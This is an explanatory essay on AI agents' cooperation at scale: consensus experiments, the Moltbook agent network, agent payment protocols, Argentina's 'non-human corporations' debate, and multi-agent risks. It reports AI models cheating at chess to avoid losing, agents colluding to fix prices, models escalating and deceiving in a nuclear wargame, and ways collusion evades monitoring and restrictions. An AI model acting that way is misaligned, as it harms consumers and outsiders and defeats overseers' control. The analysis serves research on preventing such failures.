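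Harari argues that human cooperation is flexible because people can change their institutions when they need to. These groups could also change the letter they used, but because of a hidden preference or a stubborn minority, not because the old letter had stopped working. A saboteur could exploit this weakness. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that language-model agents also changed how conventions emerged in groups they shared with people, through many small adaptations. Its experiments used only one family of models.

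### How large a group can agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) looked for the size at which a group stops being able to agree. Each agent began with one of two opinions, assigned at random, and had no reason to prefer either. At every step, one agent read a list of all the others' opinions and chose again. After an average of ten choices per agent, the researchers checked whether all the agents agreed. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

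One formula described almost every model they tested. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, m is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An agent then chooses it 50% of the time if β is 0, about 60% if β is 1, and about 83% if β is 4.

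Full agreement is harder in a large group because one dissenter is enough to prevent it. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at a time. This number drops below one when β is greater than (ln N)/2, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues use. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, so at some size they no longer reached the threshold.

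| Group members | Estimated largest group that can agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| People without formal institutions | about 200 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 |

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the best models of the time could already coordinate in larger groups than people can without institutions. The comparison is loose because the figure for people is Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships one person can maintain. The AI agents also received a complete list of the others' opinions before choosing their own, which people in a village do not. The result for GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

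Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with the models of 2026, but a related one gave less encouraging results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents exchange messages to try to agree on a number, with no agent having a stake in which number they chose. Across hundreds of simulations, the agents did not agree reliably even when all of them were honest, and larger groups did worse. Adding a few disruptive agents lowered the success rate further. Most failures were discussions that stalled or ran out of time, and few were agreements on a corrupted value. De Marzo's agents may have done better partly because they did not have to bring a discussion to a close.

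In both experiments, the agents had nothing to gain by disagreeing. Money, taxes and laws are harder to sustain than a shared letter or opinion, because a forger or a tax evader profits while everyone else follows the rules.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026. Its members are AI agents that post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents use OpenClaw, free software that runs a personal assistant on its owner's computer and works with models from several companies. The site therefore brought together agents with different owners and different models, as a test of Harari's theory should.

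Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents and nearly 19,000 communities by the time Meta bought it, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Meta confirmed the purchase on March 10. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted far fewer active agents, about 185,000, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The registration count is unreliable because one security researcher said he had created 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to Афиша Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* ("A social network for AI agents has appeared").

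Within days, the site had a religion called Crustafarianism, with lobsters as its sacred animal. One user said that his agent had invented it while he slept, then built a website and begun to preach. The religion's five tenets are based on features of the software. For example, memory is sacred, and the "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at regular intervals is a prayer. Liu wrote in *AI just created its own religion. Should we be worried about Moltbook?* that the religion gained 64 prophets and more than 100 verses in 48 hours without human involvement, but also warned that people had probably prompted many of the site's most striking posts.

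Later evidence supports the warning. Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 per account. Another investigation found that people could post directly under any agent's name. Someone else traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

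Li then used the heartbeat to estimate how often people intervened. An agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner can tell it to post at any moment. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 17.5 hours have the same average but a ratio of about 1.7. Li counted ratios below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and ratios above 1 as a sign of human influence.

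Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena he traced, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments before the site intervened.

The site's security breach provided a partial check. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The owners of these early agents were evidently paying attention, but that does not show that they wrote the posts. An agent may also post irregularly because it has nothing to post for a while, and one that posts regularly may be following detailed instructions from its owner. The percentages are best read as rough estimates.

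### Did the agents influence one another?

A million agents can post on the same site without forming a society. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether the agents on Moltbook changed in response to one another. They divided each agent's posts into batches of, for example, ten, and compared the most popular posts in a batch with the least popular. An agent that learned from votes would make its next batch more like its popular posts. The agents did this no more than the researchers would expect if the votes had been random.

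Comments had no measurable effect either. After an agent commented on a post, its own later posts were no more similar to that post than its earlier ones were. No agent kept a leading position for long. When the researchers asked on the site who its influential users were, the replies did not agree on the same names, and some referred to things that did not exist.

Ning Li's data also suggest that the conversations were shallow. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and agents returned each other's attention far less often than people do on social networks.

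In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reached a different conclusion. They report that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and that they adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. The two findings may be compatible if agents picked up a community's style of posting without changing what they usually wrote about. But the studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about how agents respond to approval, so the question remains open.

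De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that agents distributed their attention much as people do on forums, where a few posts receive most of the attention and interest fades with time. Agents that only read whatever is near the top of a page could produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence that the agents form a society.

Crustafarianism resembles Harari's shared stories, but nobody has shown that it helped agents cooperate. A religion holds strangers together when they pay for its temples, keep its fasts or trust fellow believers with their goods. An agent gives up almost nothing by writing a verse. The agents on Moltbook also had little reason to cooperate, since few of them needed anything from the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed each other's discoveries, and they began to divide up the work within hours. Moltbook is therefore stronger evidence that large numbers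 alone do not produce cooperation than that agents cannot cooperate.

### What strangers need in order to trade

Suppose Ann's agent wants to buy a tonne of flour from Ben's. The two agents come from different companies and have never dealt with each other, so they first need a common way to exchange offers. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, provides one. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents can then send it tasks. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as databases and, increasingly, to each other. According to Ning Li, both protocols are in active use in business software, programming and research. They let the agents understand an offer but don't give either agent a reason to honour a deal.

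Ann's agent also needs to know whom it is dealing with. Digital signatures can show that two messages came from the same sender, as some agents on the Hugging Face message board worked out for themselves, but reputation requires more than that. If one person can register half a million agents, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, and a cheat can write thousands of good reviews for itself. An identity protects trading partners only if it is hard to replace or can be traced to someone who can be held responsible. Moltbook did badly on both counts, and its breach exposed the keys that let anyone post as any agent.

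Payment systems for agents already exist. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. The user signs a digital statement of what the agent may buy, and the seller can check it. In x402, a system from the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays in digital currency, usually one tied to the dollar, and repeats the request. Agents can use these systems to pay without a person typing in a card number, but reliable figures on how much trade the systems carry without human approval are hard to find.

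The agents could put their agreement into a smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger that carries out the terms automatically. It might hold Ann's money and release it when a delivery company confirms that the flour has arrived. This solves part of the closed-bag problem, because neither side has to trust the other to pay or return the money. But the program can't check whether the flour is mouldy. If Ann and Ben disagree about that, they need a person or a court to decide, and a court needs someone to hold responsible.

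### Argentina's non-human corporations

At present that someone is the agent's owner, usually a company. A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It is also one of Harari's shared stories. In Davos in January 2026, he warned that AI systems might become legal persons too. According to TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he said that corporations, rivers and gods already have this status in some places, but that an AI system could use it without people acting on its behalf.

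In June, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed something close to this in a Financial Times column titled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself." RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026) reports that the column announced a category of "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. These companies could have human shareholders but would not need them. Milei compared the idea to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, whose investors could lose no more than they had put in, and hoped that Buenos Aires would become a new Amsterdam.

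Harari replied in the same newspaper within days. He argued that prison deters human managers because they care about more than their company (Harari, 2026, *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, Italian translation). A chief executive fears bankruptcy but fears ten years in prison more. An AI system has no life outside the company to protect, so if it treated bankruptcy as death, it might do anything to avoid it. He cited a 2025 study by Palisade Research, in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek often tampered with a chess game when they were about to lose.

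This argument is strongest for companies near bankruptcy, because limited liability caps the losses from a fine. Suppose a company has €1 million left and can make €10 million from an illegal deal, with a 50% chance of being caught. If caught, it forfeits the profit and pays a fine, but it can't pay more than the €1 million it has. The deal is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = €4.5 million to it on average, however large the official fine. Human managers face the same calculation, but they may also go to prison. Fines could still deter an AI system that aims at profit if its company has plenty of assets. The chess result shows that some models will cheat to win, though cheating at chess is not illegal.

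Harari's comparison of non-human corporations to the Dutch East India Company is more open to dispute. The company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and built Batavia there as the capital of its empire. Harari fears that Argentina will become an "AI state", whose people will find non-human corporations even harder to rebel against. An opinion piece, La Nación's *Milei, Harari y las ficciones que construyeron el mundo*, objects that the company conquered because it belonged to an age of empires in which firms had armies, and that modern states have since built the order that restrains firms. Harari has also raised a less violent possibility. In an interview with The Economist, quoted in Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei*, he asked what would happen if a country's richest corporation were non-human and gave politicians money in exchange for more rights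 for AIs.

Milei answered that legal recognition would make companies run by AI easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. A regulator can tax, inspect and fine a registered company more easily than an anonymous program, but only if the company has assets to seize or a person who must answer for it.

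The bill is more modest than the column. It would create "automated companies", which could operate without employees. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company, not the AI system, would be the legal person. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing boards made up entirely of AI agents. But the jurist Daniel Vítolo, quoted in UNO Entre Ríos' *Argentina debate el dilema de otorgar personería jurídica a la Inteligencia Artificial*, says humans or other companies would still have to be the administrators.

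In August, the government's leader in the Senate said her party wanted to require responsible humans. The minister Federico Sturzenegger has also promised autonomous operation under human supervision, according to La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026). Congress was still debating the bill after the announcement in the Senate.

Legal personhood matters for cooperation because companies run by AI agents could have human judges enforce their agreements, even with strangers. In CoopEval, rival models cooperated far more when software enforced their contracts. The vending machine agents abandoned their price agreement at once because nothing enforced it. Courts do not enforce illegal agreements such as price-fixing, so legal personhood would help agents trade much more than it would help them conspire. Agents can already trade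 through companies that people own, so the main changes would be that no person need own the profits or take the blame.

### Do AI systems need shared stories?

In Harari's theory, a shared story makes strangers predictable to one another. Copies of the same model get much of this predictability from their training. The agents that all chose A needed neither a story about the letter nor a conversation. This predictability lets copies work together in large numbers, and a central program can also direct them.

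Agents from different developers can rely less on common training. The letters that groups preferred in Ashery's experiments varied from model to model, and rival models differ greatly in how often they cooperate. But the agents have all learned from a great deal of the same human writing, so any of them can explain what a dollar, a deadline or a deposit is, and act accordingly. They can therefore use the institutions that people have already built, without inventing a currency or believing in one. A2A and the payment systems supply practical details that human customs leave out.

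Predictability that comes from training can disappear quickly, because a new version of a model may cooperate far less than the old one, as Affonso found. If a market depended on a particular model's behavior, the model's developer could disrupt it by releasing an update. People can also lose their belief in money, but no company can replace that belief overnight.

Using human institutions is also different from maintaining new ones. The groups in Ashery's and De Marzo's experiments each ran on a single model, and no agent profited from breaking the convention. Moltbook's agents had many models and owners, but they didn't depend on any common arrangement. The Hugging Face agents devised rules for their shared files, but they had the same developer and largely the same aim. The part of Harari's theory about millions of strangers therefore remains untested for AI systems. In a fair test, agents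 from several developers would trade for months under rules that they could change and that some could profit from breaking.

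## Should AI systems be made better or worse at cooperating?

Many AI researchers want AI systems to become better at cooperating, the opposite of what Harari reportedly hopes for. They call their programme cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Most of the group that wrote the paper worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

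### The case for better cooperation

Like Harari, Dafoe and colleagues think that humans succeeded by cooperating, and that one person without a community and its inherited tools can't achieve much. But they draw a different conclusion, arguing that since machines are taking on more of the work of human society, they should also be able to take part in its cooperation.

They also think people cooperate so badly that they need help. COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost the world economy an estimated tens of trillions of dollars. Almost every country would gain from more vaccine research and faster reports of outbreaks, yet each would prefer the others to pay, and each has reasons to hide an outbreak of its own.

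The programme concentrates on four abilities. The table gives examples of each from self-driving cars and from preparing for a pandemic.

| Ability | On the road | In a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | judging whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car | knowing what other countries can afford and stand to lose, so that they can agree on a fair division of the cost |
| Communication | warning the cars behind about debris | reporting an outbreak in a way that others will believe |
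| Commitment | promising to keep moving if another car makes room | keeping a promise to share supplies when voters want to hoard them |
| Institutions | a congestion charge that makes the whole road faster | an international body that coordinates the response |

Commitment is the ability Ann and Ben lacked when they traded closed bags. On a busy road, a driver may be willing to let another car cross her lane but not stay in it. If the other car can't commit to moving on, she won't make room, and both may lose time.

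The programme includes tools for people, such as translation software and reputation systems. Someone who shares Harari's hope could welcome these, because they help people cooperate without making AI systems better at cooperating with one another. The disagreement is about AI agents that bargain and make promises themselves.

### What happens when agents fail to cooperate

Harari's hope does not account for the harm that AI systems can do by failing to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to make their actions fit together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Examples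 include overfishing, lawsuits and war. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, so it is the only one of the three that would be prevented if Harari's hope came true.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5 that controlled simulated cars. They trained one to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as drivers do in the US, and the other to the left, as drivers do in India. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but with one car following each, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. The researchers chose rules that were bound to clash and used a model that is now old, so the result shows how the failure happens but not how common it is.

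They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve, because agents with the same goal benefit from telling each other their plans. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can be better at pursuing selfish aims. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. Each assistant would be doing what its user wanted, so making AI systems obey their users does not prevent conflict when the users' interests clash.

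### The flash crash of 2010

Simple programs can cause trouble just by reacting to each other. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million because each kept changing its price in response to the other's. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its competitor and the other always charges 30% more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, so a $100 book reaches $24 million after about 50 rounds.

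A similar feedback loop contributed to the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. US regulators later reported that a fund's program had begun selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Very fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading interrupted the loop, and futures prices began to recover.

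At the height of the crash, trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, more recent studies have concluded that the fast programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

The crash shows that programs can do enormous damage without cooperating. It is weaker evidence that better cooperation would have helped. The programs had no shared plan and no time to negotiate, and only an outside rule stopped them. The halt was an institution as defined in the table above, but people had designed it, and it worked on programs that could not cooperate.

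### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Conflict between AI systems would be most dangerous if they advised or commanded rival armies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

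A turn went as follows.

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move.
2. It announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
3. Both actions took effect at the same time. The side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a bigger gap between the actions brought a bigger gain.
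4. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made them more extreme. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one.

A game ended when one side had gained enough territory, one side surrendered, both chose all-out war, or time ran out. The models were told of a deadline in 12 of the games. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear strikes |
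|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it escalated sharply and often won. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more peaceful than it was.

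Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme actions.

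Models did not reliably show restraint when playing against copies of themselves. Two instances of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two instances of Claude used one by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. These are single games, but they suggest that copies of a model won't necessarily make peace just because they reason alike.

The rules explain much of the aggression. Each side gained territory by escalating, always at the other's expense, so making a concession usually meant moving closer to defeat. Some instructions also encouraged boldness, such as a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The study is therefore better evidence of how models fight when they have to win than of whether they would accept a settlement that benefited both sides. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

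No people played these games, but earlier studies suggest a similar conclusion. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation and also arms control, which is a better test of cooperation because both sides can gain from an agreement.

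### The same skills help agents collude

Settling a crisis and conspiring require the same abilities, so developers can't teach AI systems to do one without also teaching them to do the other. An agent that understands what its partner wants also knows where the partner is weak. An agent that can convince others when it is honest has learned what makes a message convincing, which is just as useful for lying. In Payne's games, Claude matched its announced actions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, which built trust, but went beyond them 70% of the time at middle levels.

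Commitment has the same problem. A kidnapper who can prove that he will release the hostage is more likely to get the ransom, and Hammond and colleagues make this point about criminals who lock up a company's data and promise to restore it. A threat is also more effective when the person making it cannot back out. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead. The system deterred an attack only to the extent that it was hard to stop, which would also have made it hard to stop after a false alarm.

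Two petrol stations that keep to a high price need the same trust and patience as two countries that keep to a treaty. *Algorithmic collusion* judged in 2021 that AI systems were not very likely to collude successfully at the time, but warned that leading researchers' interest in cooperative AI could change this. Language models have since fixed prices in simulations, apparently without special training in cooperation. They seem to have learned enough about how to cooperate from ordinary text, so stopping research on cooperative AI would probably not have prevented the price-fixing.

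Dafoe and colleagues recognise these dangers but suggest, for three reasons, that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. First, cooperation by definition benefits the people who take part, and only sometimes harms outsiders as a side effect. Second, when everyone gets better at threatening and deceiving, the gains tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched. Third, in evolution and history, larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than small ones that live at others' expense.

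All three reasons depend on the improvements being widely shared. If AI systems become much better at cooperating with each other and people do not, people may be the outsiders. People's ability to resist deception would not improve as fast either, so the chess comparison would fail. The argument from history has a similar weakness. Larger groups benefited their members, but Harari's chimpanzees gained nothing from the growth of human cooperation. The hypothesis is therefore a much stronger reason to build agents that cooperate with people than to build agents that cooperate only with each other.

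### Can developers separate the good uses from the bad?

One reply is to develop skills that are mainly useful for honest cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues suggest starting with messages that bind nobody, because an agent can ignore them if they don't help. Other candidates are trusted mediators, hardware that can prove what it has observed, and contracts that need everyone's consent. An agent that could bind itself only by mutual agreement would find it harder to blackmail anyone, because it couldn't commit to a threat on its own.

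Mutual consent does not prevent collusion, though, because the members of a cartel all consent to it and the customers who pay for it have no say. An outsider can support cooperation without supporting collusion by enforcing some agreements and not others, as courts do when they uphold sales contracts but not price-fixing. Rival models cooperated under enforced contracts in CoopEval, whereas the vending machine cartel, which nothing enforced, broke down at once.

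This is encouraging, but the two experiments differed in many ways besides enforcement. Some agents can also collude without a court to enforce their agreement, as the programs in Calvano's simulated market did when they kept prices high by punishing each other. Selective enforcement should work best against collusion between agents that rarely meet and can't retaliate.

Another possibility is to leave agents' skill at cooperating alone and train them to refuse harmful uses of it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether competing agents would accept secret tools that help them work together, after being told that using the tools would be unfair to the other players. Both partners had to consent. The experimenters recorded whether agents accepted the offer separately from what they did afterwards, so they could distinguish willingness to collude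 from skill at it. They also offered fair tools for comparison and worded the offer in six ways.

Whether agents refused to collude depended on the wording. An agent can therefore be unwilling to collude but still able to, since a change of wording doesn't reduce its ability. The pricing experiments with GPT-4 support this, because a few lines of instructions changed how far the agents raised prices. But a refusal that depends on wording is a weak protection, because a company could use wording that leads to higher prices, either deliberately or by accident.

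### Making collusion harder

Developers and lawmakers can also limit the opportunities for collusion, as Drexler proposed, without reducing agents' skills. Hammond and colleagues found very little research on how to do this, and most of it concerned narrow economic settings. The evidence for each of the main proposals is therefore indirect.

Using models from different developers is meant to stop agents from relying on their similar thinking. It also reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them. It did not prevent the vending machine cartel, whose three members came from rival companies. The main drawback is more misunderstanding. The two driving models are an extreme example, but any team whose members have different habits will need to explain more to one another. A company may also have to give some work to a model it considers second best.

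Using different models is most worthwhile where one agent checks another's work. A team of agents writing one program together has less to gain from it, but even there a company could use one model to write the code and another to review it.

Restricting agents' messages and memory hinders collusion that depends on favours or punishment. When Calvano and colleagues removed their pricing programs' memory, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which sellers found it harder to collude when they had fewer prices to choose from, such as whole euros instead of cents. Coarser prices limit what the programs can do without restricting their communication, but they also prevent an honest seller from setting exactly the price it wants.

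These restrictions can greatly hurt a team's performance. The agents that wrote the C compiler depended on shared files to know who was doing what, and the agents that shared a lake in GovSim rarely preserved the fish unless they could talk. But in CooperBench, pairs that could exchange messages did no better than pairs that could not. So a manager could test whether a team needs a communication channel before providing one, and could give a new agent notes about the project without telling it which agents it has dealt with before.

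Restrictions also have to work in practice, and they failed in OpenAI's July test. Copies of a model may not need messages to cooperate, so limits on communication are more useful when the systems run on different models.

Keeping records of agents' messages interferes much less with their work, since the agents can exchange messages as before. But somebody has to read the records, which may contain private information such as medical details or the highest price a company is willing to pay. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on ways to check agents' behaviour without exposing private data, but most of these methods are not yet ready for everyday use with large models.

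Investigators used records to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, but the records did not stop it because nobody acted on them in time. Records protect people only if someone reads them soon enough and has the authority to stop the agents.

Collusion can also be hard to recognise in a record of what agents said. *Colosseum* (2026) presents a method for auditing teams of agents for collusion, including collusion that nobody prompted. In one example run, agents tell each other which parts of a job they will take and give low cost and suitable skills as their reasons. Sellers dividing up a market could write almost the same messages, so an auditor also has to know whose interests the agents were supposed to serve.

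The last proposal is to make owners pay for harm that their agents cause. This would give companies a reason to adopt whichever of the other limits suits their business, and to stop using agents they can't control. But harm from a group of agents is difficult to divide among their owners. Suppose two companies' agents together cause €1 million of damage, and a court makes each company pay half. One company could have prevented all of it for €600,000. That would have been worthwhile for society, but it would have saved the company only €500,000, so the company had no financial reason to do it. The court could fix this by charging the full amount to the company that could have prevented the harm, if it could tell which one that was.

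Liability could also discourage useful cooperation. A company that might have to pay for the mistakes of other companies' agents may forbid its own agents to deal with them, or require an employee to approve every agreement, which removes much of the speed that makes agents attractive. Direct tests of liability for AI agents are hard to find. The closest are the enforced contracts in CoopEval, where models behave differently when they lose points for cheating. Liability would have to influence agents through their owners, who may not know what their agents are doing until after the harm occurs.
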